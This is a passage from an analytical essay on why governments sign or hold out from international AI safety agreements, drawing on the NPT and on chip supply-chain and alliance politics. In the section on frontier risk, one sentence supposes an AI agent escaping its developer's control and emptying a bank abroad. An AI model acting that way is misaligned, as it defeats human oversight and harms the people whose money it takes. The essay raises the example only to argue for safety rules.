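Hedging governments wait to see how a technology turns out, while others say they already know enough to object to the terms. They argue that countries that already have a powerful technology write safety rules that also preserve their lead. In their view, any other country that signs promises not to do what the rule-writers did a few years earlier, and so accepts second place, perhaps permanently.

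This objection combines two complaints. The first is that a latecomer gives up more than it gets back, which money, technology or training could put right. The second is that the rules give some countries a lower status, which no compensation can make acceptable. A government with only the first complaint should sign once the offer improves, while one with the second should turn down even an offer that would leave it better off and hold out for rules that bind everyone alike. Diplomats tend to make both complaints in the same speech, so a government's later behaviour is a better guide to which one it means.

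### The bargain in the NPT

The NPT explicitly divides its members into two classes. Five countries had tested a nuclear weapon before its 1967 cut-off and could join and keep their arsenals: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member must forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. The five have no such duty, though each has volunteered some of its facilities for inspection.

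The other members get two things in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members that can help with equipment and know-how agree to do so. Under Article VI, all members must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

One side of this exchange is much firmer than the other. A country without nuclear weapons is bound from the day it joins, and inspectors check that it complies. Article VI sets no deadline, specifies no number of warheads to cut and provides for no inspectors. Article IV is vague too. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed among themselves to restrict exports of the most sensitive technology. Many developing countries saw this as going back on the deal.

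### India's case against the treaty

India belonged to the eighteen-nation committee in Geneva that negotiated the NPT, and in 1965 its diplomats set out at the United Nations five conditions for a treaty. The nuclear powers would not pass weapons or weapons technology to others, and they would not use nuclear weapons against countries that had none. They would protect such countries, through the UN, from nuclear threats. They would also make real progress on disarmament, including a ban on tests and a freeze on production. In exchange, the other countries would not build or acquire the bomb.

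The final text, which came mostly from American and Soviet drafts, met the first and last of these conditions. It confined disarmament to Article VI and left the promise of protection to a separate Security Council resolution. India was among the 21 states that abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4 in June 1968, and it has never signed.

India's complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty changed over the years. In 1967 it was about what India would get in return for joining. India's delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, said that countries with civilian nuclear programmes could tolerate a nuclear weapons "apartheid" but not an atomic apartheid in their economic development. He wanted India to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and mines, but the treaty reserved these for the five recognised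 nuclear-weapon states.

By 1998 the complaint was about status. India tested five nuclear devices that May, and a few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in an essay, *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Singh argued that when NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they made the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear powers legitimate forever. He asked why nuclear deterrence would not work in India if it had kept the peace in the West. Singh still called for global disarmament, but he also argued that India was entitled to the kind of weapons that Trivedi had said others could keep.

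### Whether fairness was the real motive

The obvious alternative explanation is that India feared China. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964. Two months after the test, India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, raised with the British government the idea of a security guarantee from the nuclear powers. In 1967 Indira Gandhi's government sent two senior officials to Moscow, Washington and other capitals to ask for one. They came back with little more than an offer that the Security Council would act if someone attacked India with nuclear weapons, and any permanent member could veto that action. In April 1968 Gandhi told parliament that national security would guide India's decision on the treaty.

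Andrew Kennedy's *India's Nuclear Odyssey* (2011) makes the security case in detail, arguing that India held back from building an arsenal while it could count on tacit protection from the superpowers, and moved towards one when that protection weakened in the 1980s and India's disarmament diplomacy failed. George Perkovich's *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) gives more weight to domestic politics, ambitious scientists, and India's wish, as a former colony, for equal standing.

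The security account explains why India refused when most countries in its position did not, which fairness cannot explain. Mexico sat on the same committee and joined, and well over a hundred other countries accepted the same second-class terms. At the time of India's 1998 tests, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton and justified them by pointing to China and Pakistan, without mentioning apartheid.

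Fairness better explains India's slowness. If India had only feared China, it would probably not have waited ten years after the Chinese test to carry out its own, called it peaceful, and then gone 24 years without another. In 1988 Rajiv Gandhi, then prime minister, proposed a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2010, under which countries able to build the bomb would promise not to. That looks like an offer to accept limits if they applied to everyone. The plan also fits Kennedy's account, though, since a disarmed China would have been no threat. The nuclear powers never took up the plan, so nobody found out whether India meant it.

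India probably did object sincerely to the unequal terms of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the threat from China gave it a reason to act on that objection. India later accepted a deal that let it buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. Its government was evidently willing to accept an unequal system that made an exception for India.

### Argentina and Brazil

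Argentina and Brazil are a cleaner test, because neither had a nuclear-armed neighbour. Both abstained in the 1968 vote on the treaty. Argentine diplomats called it the disarmament of the disarmed, and the Brazilian ambassador João Augusto de Araújo Castro described it as part of an attempt to freeze the distribution of world power. Both countries then secretly built uranium enrichment plants, partly out of suspicion of each other.

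Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. If unfair terms had kept them out, the terms should have improved by then, but they had not. If anything, the indefinite extension of 1995 had made them worse. The changes were mostly domestic. Civilian governments replaced the generals in the 1980s, opened their nuclear sites to each other and wanted better access to foreign technology and credit.

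Part of the story does favour the fairness view. In 1991, before they accepted the treaty, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Each first accepted full inspection from an equal, under an arrangement they had designed themselves. Brazil has also kept complaining since it joined the treaty. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out tougher inspections until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. So the grievance was real, and a state can hold it for decades as a member.

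### What is unequal about AI

Governments that make the same argument about AI usually start with compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. At the Paris summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governance was also about access for the Global South, where compute, talent, data and money are scarcest. In Geneva in July 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called public support for AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" beside private spending on infrastructure, according to Johnson in *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

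Some governments also worry about who controls the models. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. The group, which also includes India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, called in its leaders' statement on AI at the summit for UN-centred governance that meets the needs of developing countries. Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed there that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of sale.

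Few countries can test AI models themselves, and the rest have to trust others' results, even on ordinary safety. allAfrica reports that a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A model that passes a test in English in London or Washington may still be unsafe in Kenya.

The last inequality is in who takes part when governments set the rules. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that only seven countries belonged to all of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, Bletchley among them, while 118 belonged to none. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise notes that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant international work. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the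 UN's first dialogue on AI, in July 2026, had never joined a discussion of AI before. Speakers at a University of Nairobi forum that November warned that excluding countries from rule-making would deepen inequality, according to allAfrica's *Nairobi Forum Puts Africa's Voice At Centre of Global Ai Governance Debate* (2026), though they were scholars and lawyers, not government representatives.

Official texts from these regions express similar views. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 adopted a declaration on AI that proposed a $60 billion fund for the continent. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive and cooperative AI development*, the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 makes wider access to AI resources one of its seven themes and also notes respect for national sovereignty. The Gulf states fit this pattern less well. The United Arab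 Emirates signed the BRICS statement, but in November 2025 it offered $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, which makes it look more like a future supplier than a country asking for help.

So far, India's old case against the NPT applies only in part to AI. The NPT restricts the countries without nuclear weapons and lets the five recognized nuclear powers keep theirs. The AI texts of 2026 mostly target companies that build frontier models. These companies are largely American and Chinese, so the heaviest duties would fall on the countries that lead in AI, while a country with no such company gives up almost nothing by endorsing mandatory testing.

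That could change if an international institution set capability thresholds, as the Call for Control suggests. Suppose that from 2030 any model above a certain level needed approval before release. The rule would apply to everyone, but an Indian company reaching that level in 2031 would face tests, costs and possibly a refusal that American companies had not faced when they passed it. The leaders would also have most of the qualified evaluators. For a country that hopes to catch up, who sets the threshold and when matters more than the wording about inclusion.

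A video message from Macron, shown in Bridgetown, may have given such countries another reason for suspicion. According to allAfrica, he said that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, and he wanted market access to depend on accepting its principles. If that condition ever applied to countries as well as companies, a government that had no part in writing the principles might well see it as another unequal bargain like the NPT.

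### The votes at the United Nations

Many of these governments prefer to discuss AI at the UN, where each has one vote. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reported that 128 of 194 delegations raised AI in the Assembly's debate that September, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | Adopted without a vote | – | – |
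| February 2026 | Appoint the panel's 40 members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Committee draft on the UN's role in AI, the panel and the dialogue | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The first resolution created both bodies, as Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel* records. The panel writes an annual report on the evidence about AI and has no regulatory power. Even so, the United States insisted on a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Newsday. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* describes the US objection as mandate overreach. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that spoke together with China, welcomed the appointments and stressed that selection should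 be transparent and regionally diverse.

The holdout in that vote was the country with the most advanced AI companies. A state that leads in AI has little to gain from a forum where it can lose by 115 votes, and a state far behind values the forum for the same reason. But supporting the panel commits a state to nothing, and 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

The November vote was much closer. Russia proposed the draft, and its deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, said AI must not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies, according to Алешин (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in creating AI and in setting its rules. The European Union, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and the United States voted against the draft. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided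 vote* reports that the United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies, while Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

The 79 votes do not show how many countries think AI safety texts are unfair, because some governments vote against almost anything Russia proposes and others vote with it for reasons unrelated to AI. Norway voted no although its prime minister had launched the Call for Control two months earlier. Zambia gave the most useful explanation. It abstained because developing countries had no secured funds to take part properly in the second dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. Zambia has no obvious geopolitical stake in the matter, and securing those funds would address its complaint.

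### Whether frontier risk is the wrong priority

A government could think an agreement's terms are fair and still object to its subject. The most capable models are a distant concern for a ministry dealing with online fraud, unreliable electricity and chatbots that give bad medical advice in the local language. Deepfakes are also already causing harm. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the Geneva dialogue that a reported 99% of them are sexual and 96% target women and girls. On this view, an agreement about frontier AI takes scarce officials away from problems they could address. The summits' names show a similar change in emphasis, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

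Supporters of the safety texts reply that the damage would spread beyond the countries that built the models. The Dutch government's version of the Paris Call describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global". An AI agent that escaped its developer's control in California could empty a bank in Barbados, and a pathogen designed with a model's help would cross borders. Poor countries might suffer more from either because they have weaker cyber defences and fewer hospitals. The UN's scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users.

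The reply is right about who would suffer, but it does not show that Zambia or Brazil signing would make the harm less likely, since only a few countries have frontier developers. The reply also supports the complaint that the bargain is unequal, because a country that would share the damage has a good claim to help set the thresholds.

Few of these governments deny the danger. India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to the UK government, the signatories agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it helped people make chemical or biological weapons. They dispute how much attention frontier risk should get and what should come with it.

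### What would bring these states in

If the fairness view is right, states that stay out should join when the bargain improves, even if their rivals don't, whereas on the insurance view they should join when they can see that their rivals are bound. Better terms might include money, as with the fund that helped developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. For AI, they might include chips, help with testing, or a vote on thresholds.

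Signatories of the Call for Control want to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and their requests include expertise for every region. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed at the launch, according to the list from the President of the Republic of Finland, but the United States and China did not. The objection that the bargain is unequal is therefore not uniform across the Global South. At least two large African countries thought the terms good enough, or the risk serious enough, to sign.

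South Africa's signature looks like a change of mind, since the country was missing from the Bletchley Declaration, as TechCentral noted in 2023. But it may not have been invited, and the Bletchley text also expressed support for helping developing countries. Kenya's signature is less informative, because Kenya had also endorsed Bletchley and the Seoul statement and has signed most of what hosts have proposed, whatever the terms.

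India fits the prediction badly. It endorsed Bletchley and the Seoul statement, which dealt with frontier risk and offered developing countries little, but was absent from the launch of the Call for Control, which offered them somewhat more. If access were the main obstacle, we would expect the reverse. India may have judged the offer empty because the Call for Control comes with no money, or it may dislike the proposal for an international institution that could set standards and verify them. The second objection would be about status and consistent with India's record on the NPT, but a hedging state would dislike the same proposal.

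States that stay out may get a better offer. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips that countries could share, and that Guterres urged governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year. Guterres has also proposed a global fund for AI capacity. If donors finance such a fund and India, Brazil and Zambia then accept a text with real obligations, that will be the best evidence so far for the fairness view. If the money arrives and they still stay out, their governments and the researchers who took the complaint at face value will need a different explanation.

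## The view that chip and alliance ties decide who signs

The regional pools of AI chips that governments discussed in Bridgetown would need a supplier. Most of the best chips come from Nvidia, an American company that needs Washington's permission to sell them in many countries. A government that depends on such permission may decide whether to sign an AI safety text with its chip supply in mind. It would work out what Washington and Beijing would tolerate, and sign if neither was likely to object strongly. The text's wording and fairness would then matter less than which other governments dislike it.

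Chip and alliance ties can explain why a state did not sign only if it depends on another country for something it cannot easily replace, and that country cares whether it signs. Trade figures can establish the dependence, but it is much harder to show that the other country cares. For example, American officials who object to a Dutch company's sales to China may not care whether the Dutch government endorses common tests for AI models.

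The clearest sign of such pressure would still be a state that changed its mind soon after its patron did.

### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

Nvidia designs its chips in California, largely with American software, and pays other companies to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which use light to project the design onto the wafer. Japanese companies supply many of the wafers and most of the light-sensitive coatings that record the pattern. The finished processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly South Korean, because slower memory would leave it idle much of the time. Other companies build the processors into servers and install them where they can get enough electricity.

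| Stage | Where | Approximate position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of EUV machines |
| Materials and equipment | Japan | About half of silicon wafers and nine-tenths of the most advanced coatings |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | About nine-tenths of the most advanced processors |
| Memory | South Korea | About four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory |
| Packaging, testing and data centres | Malaysia | About 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing |
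| Trade and transit | Singapore | 18% of Nvidia's sales by billing address, under 2% by delivery |
| Power, capital and hosting | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Few chips so far, but a campus planned in Abu Dhabi would draw 5 gigawatts |
| Market and talent | India | About a fifth of the world's chip design engineers |

Most of these shares are rough industry estimates, and they change with the definition of "advanced".

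The United States controls more of this chain than its place at the design stage suggests. Under its foreign direct product rule, it can require a licence for a chip made entirely abroad if American software or equipment helped to make it. The rule covers almost every advanced chip.

### What each position lets a state do

The Netherlands has the tightest chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that they can deny it to everyone else. Without new EUV machines from ASML, chipmakers could not expand advanced production, and a rival would need many years to catch up. But ASML's machines contain American parts, including the light source, and roughly a third of its machine sales in 2025 went to China, so the United States and China can both hurt the company. Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* describes the MATCH Act, an American bill under which foreign companies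 that ignored limits on business with China could lose access to US components, software or customers. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, replied that "every country is responsible for its own laws".

China has already retaliated once by cutting off chip exports. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China stopped exports from the company's Chinese plants. Carmakers began to run short of simple chips within weeks, and the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control that November.

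Japan is in a similar position, though it supplies more products and has less of a monopoly in each. It too sells a lot of equipment to China and buys critical minerals there. In 2010, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute at sea. For both countries, a strong supply position probably favours signing safety texts. Their customers cannot easily replace them, so they can risk causing a little annoyance, and nothing in the texts restricts companies that make lithography machines or wafers.

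Taiwan's chip factories matter more than any of this, yet Taiwan has almost no part in AI safety diplomacy. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and summit hosts rarely invite it, so its absence from a list of signatories does not mean it refused to sign. It relies on American weapons and deals with Washington directly. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* cites a January 2026 joint statement by the two on supply-chain cooperation.

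South Korea may be the chip-making country most exposed to pressure from both the United States and China. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of the memory chips, also run large factories in China and need American permission to send US equipment there. In 2017 China shut dozens of shops belonging to Lotte, a South Korean company that had given up land for an American missile defence system. South Korea therefore has reason to sign uncontroversial technical texts and to wait on more contentious ones. Its record fits that pattern, but it would also fit a government that simply prefers technical work.

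Malaysia and Singapore have less to bargain with, since a company can put a data centre or a trading office somewhere else. Their position mainly leads others to suspect that chips pass through them to China. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips. Both countries also trade heavily with China, so they have good reason to avoid signing any text that looks like one camp's project, unless they can also sign one from the other camp.

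The Gulf states offer electricity, land and capital when American companies are short of power. This helps them get a hearing in Washington, but they need a new licence for each large batch of chips, so the US government can renew its demands each time. India offers a market of 1.4 billion people and many of the engineers who design chips. Its leverage works slowly because shutting out a foreign AI company would also hurt Indian users.

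Suppliers can now cut off access to AI models as well as chips. *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* (Simanjuntak, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States abruptly restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos 5, which were then Anthropic's most advanced models, citing national security. It later reversed the decision. India asked for assurances that this would not happen again, and European leaders used the episode to argue for depending less on American models.

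### Pax Silica

The US State Department also launched Pax Silica in December 2025, a group of countries that aims to secure the minerals, energy, factories and data centres behind AI, with less reliance on China. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, lists the first seven signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August 2026.

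Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025) quotes an academic on why Washington picked the signatories. In the academic's view, Japan and South Korea brought chip manufacturing, Australia minerals, Israel AI and defence technology, and the United Kingdom influence over standards and intelligence. The academic placed the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates in an "outer ring" of countries that had joined the early talks without signing.

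The founding declaration is non-binding, Ng (2025) reported in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*. When journalists asked what members would have to do, the official in charge, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, mentioned sharing information but gave few details. One analyst in the Science|Business article *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* called it largely a symbolic gesture. Membership also did not change the rules for buying chips. In March, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Pax Silica promised trusted partners access to American technology with no licensing requirements attached yet.

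The Netherlands took six months to sign the Pax Silica declaration. *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists the country's reasons as economic security, finance, jobs and keeping its lead in chips. The European Union joined the same week, according to *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026). Less than two weeks later, according to the Government of the Netherlands, Sjoerdsma left for three days in China to strengthen trade ties. Dutch ministers evidently did not think joining an American group obliged them to stop dealing with Beijing.

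India signed the US-led Pax Silica declaration in February 2026, during the week of its own AI summit. Its officials spoke against "weaponised dependency" (a phrase in the headline of *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Declaration*, 2026), meaning a supplier's use of its position to coerce customers. The Carnegie Endowment noted that some commentators saw Pax Silica as a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints, and if they were right, India had a reason to join.

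A second Pax Silica text, a statement on AI that some 35 countries signed in June 2026, competes more directly with safety declarations. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg said there was "no ceiling to technology", according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). It seems awkward to sign the statement and then ask for mandatory tests before companies release a model.

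Estonia became a Pax Silica observer and signed the AI statement on 25 June, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Three months later it was among the first to sign the Call for Control. Finland and Norway, whose leaders launched the Call for Control, had both joined Pax Silica in the spring. Joining the American group first may have given these governments some room to disagree with Washington later. But Canada signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call while it was only a participant in Pax Silica, so governments did not need to be members to sign.

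### The November 2026 pact

On 15 November 2026, six days after the Paris Call, members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported a pact of nine governments, but the final number was ten. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) and later reports list the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

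Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial sites, and the security of the technology itself. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The declaration refers to economic coercion and unauthorised transfers of technology but does not name China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle" and argued that excluding China would raise costs for everyone.

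Money is the obvious inducement, but little of it is certain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and found no record of how much it had spent. A separate project of up to $50 million would check cargo electronically, starting in Panama, and speed up shipments that qualified. A port state like Singapore would have some reason to want its own cargo to qualify.

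Only Japan and the United Kingdom appear on both the San Francisco list and the Paris Call list of 10 November. The other eight San Francisco signatories, including the United States, endorsed the supply text but not the safety text. This is roughly what the supply view predicts. The evidence would be stronger if those eight had avoided every safety text, but Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control in September.

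The Netherlands did the opposite, signing the Paris Call but not the San Francisco Declaration, though probably not by choice. The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration were also the first ten governments to sign the original Pax Silica declaration, and Helberg convened them at what he called a founders' retreat. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, so it may not have been invited.

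### China's organisation

China's counterpart, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, is based in Shanghai, where its 29 original members signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's summary of the terms describes an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes beneficial, safe and fair AI. The organisation is not part of the UN. Its founders include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

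Unlike the Pax Silica texts, the agreement needs formal approval at home. China became the first member to approve it in November, by which time there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Few details have emerged about what members must do, but what they can expect to receive is clearer. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that, at the conference where the body was launched, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

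Five states in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, were among the 29 original members. The Asset's *Five ASEAN countries join China-led AI group* lists them as Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar. Singapore was not one of them. Its digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that the government would consider China's invitation alongside its other commitments, and that ASEAN had no position on either the Chinese body or Pax Silica. Singapore may be one of the nine later members. Kazakhstan has joined both groups, which shows that neither Washington nor Beijing has so far made membership exclusive.

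This matters for the supply view because, if a country can join both superpowers' own projects, it is not obvious why either would punish it for signing a Norwegian and Finnish text about testing.

### Chip licences for the Gulf

Gulf governments have felt supplier pressure most directly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given 18 close partners nearly unrestricted access to American chips and capped sales to most other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May and began making deals instead.

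The deal with the United Arab Emirates covered the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati side agreed to finance American data centres at least as large. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems so it could work with American companies.

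In July 2026 Washington relaxed its chip curbs on the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The Emirati foreign minister signed the Call for Control two months later. Washington relaxed the curbs because of a war, and there is no sign that it had ever objected to the Emirates signing a safety text. The timing therefore gives little support to the supply view's likely explanation, that the licences freed the government to sign.

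Under the licences, the United States gets specific concessions such as investment, security checks and reduced ties to Chinese suppliers in return for chips. The published conditions do not mention AI declarations.

### Whether position predicts signature

The table compares the eight states from the supply chain, leaving out Taiwan because hosts seldom invite it. It uses three non-binding texts: the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2026, and the Paris Call as it stood on 10 November 2026.

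| State | Supply position | US security tie | Chinese technology tie | REAIM 2023 | REAIM 2026 | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Sole source of EUV machines | NATO ally | Large sales of chip machines to China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Materials and equipment | Defence treaty | Large sales of chip equipment to China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Memory | Defence treaty | Memory factories in China | Yes | Yes | No |
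| Singapore | Trade and transit | US forces use its bases, no defence treaty | Major trading partner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malaysia | Packaging and data centres | Limited cooperation | Founder of China's AI organisation | Yes | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Power and capital | Hosts US forces | Chinese telecoms equipment | No | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Power and capital | Defence agreement | Chinese cloud and telecoms companies | No | No | No |
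| India | Market and talent | Defence partner, no alliance | Reliance on Chinese components | No | No | No |

The signing record is a poor fit for the simplest supply theory, which is that states with the most to lose from American displeasure will avoid texts the United States avoids. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all rely on Washington for defence and for permission to trade in chips, and all three endorsed the 2026 REAIM text, which the United States declined. The Netherlands fits the theory worst, because it holds the tightest chokepoint in the chip supply chain and Congress was considering a bill aimed at companies like ASML, yet the Dutch government signed everything in the table and the Call for Control.

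A revised theory fits the evidence better. It holds that states that make something nobody else can make are hard to punish, so they can sign what they like, while states that buy or host chips have to be careful. All three manufacturing states endorsed the 2026 REAIM text, but only one of the other five states did.

But this pattern could easily be due to chance. If four of the eight states had signed at random, all three manufacturers would have been among them in 5 of the 70 possible combinations. That makes the pattern weak evidence, especially since the theory was revised after its first version failed. The three manufacturers are also rich democracies with American defence treaties, and two of them founded the REAIM series, so the table cannot show which of these facts matters. Adding the Call for Control weakens the pattern further, since Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed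 it at the launch and Japan and South Korea did not.

Eight cases are too few to establish that a state's position in the chip supply chain affects whether it signs, though they can illustrate the claim. A serious test would need many more states, including some that manufacture chips outside the American alliance system. Apart from China, hardly any such states exist.

### What happened when the superpowers stopped signing

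The REAIM series offers another test with more countries. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57 endorsers in 2023, including the United States and China. Neither is on the 2026 list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If states follow their patrons, many of the other 55 should have left too.

Thirty-three of those 55 endorsed the new text, 22 did not, and 12 newcomers joined. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are among the 22, and all four depend heavily on American protection against Russia. Malaysia and Qatar also dropped out. Supporters of the alliance view could reasonably cite these cases.

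On the other hand, Finland, Norway and Romania also border Russia or Ukraine, and they still signed in 2026. Ukraine, which depends heavily on American weapons, joined that year though it was not on the earlier list. The 2026 text was also more demanding, and some of the missing states may not have attended the summit. Patrons may have influenced a minority of the 55, but most signed again without either superpower.

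### Whether middle powers can keep their freedom by acting together

Some researchers accept that each middle power is weak alone but deny that this decides who signs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concedes that none can match American or Chinese AI, but argues that collectively they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". They hold complementary parts of the supply chain, and a great power that can easily punish one of them would hurt itself by punishing twenty.

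Signing in large numbers could protect states from retaliation. Suppose that a state gains 10 from signing a text and loses 60 if a supplier retaliates, and that the supplier can punish only three signatories. If five states sign, each has a three-in-five chance of being punished and an expected loss of 36, so none should sign. If twenty sign, the chance falls to 15% and the expected loss to 9, which makes signing worthwhile. States break even at 18 signatories. A launch with many leaders on the same day, like that of the Call for Control, would then reduce the risk to each state as well as bring publicity, because no state has to go first.

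The example assumes that the supplier punishes members at random, which understates the risk to the coalition. A sensible supplier would punish the most dependent members. Those states would then stay out, the next most dependent would become the likely targets, and the group could shrink until it contained only states that the supplier could not hurt without badly hurting itself. To prevent this, the stronger members would have to protect the weaker ones, perhaps by sharing computing power or promising a joint response, but the Call for Control contains no such promise.

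Simanjuntak suggests that ASEAN countries could bargain with Washington as a bloc, using the common standards in their new digital trade agreement. They could ask for technology transfer, or for advance notice before the United States cuts off access to advanced models. But Simanjuntak thinks this is unlikely. The Philippines and Indonesia have most of the region's critical minerals, which would give the bloc most of its bargaining power, but they also have the most to gain from separate deals. The Philippines has already joined Pax Silica and is getting a 4,000-acre industrial zone, while Indonesia and Malaysia have signed their own trade agreements with the United States.

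The Dutch case suggests that a coalition would need the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and probably Japan and South Korea. These three countries could do real harm to a superpower that punished a smaller member. But they could also do well outside a coalition, and so far none has offered to risk its chip industry to protect another country's right to sign a declaration.

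## How many members an agreement needs, and which ones

How much harm a holdout does depends on what that state could do and on what the agreement is for. The Netherlands matters to a coalition of middle powers because of one company, the chip-equipment maker ASML, and most states have nothing comparable to offer or withhold. An effort to eradicate a disease can fail because one country has poor clinics, whereas deflecting an asteroid requires only one country with a sufficiently capable rocket.

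### Total effort, the weakest participant and the strongest

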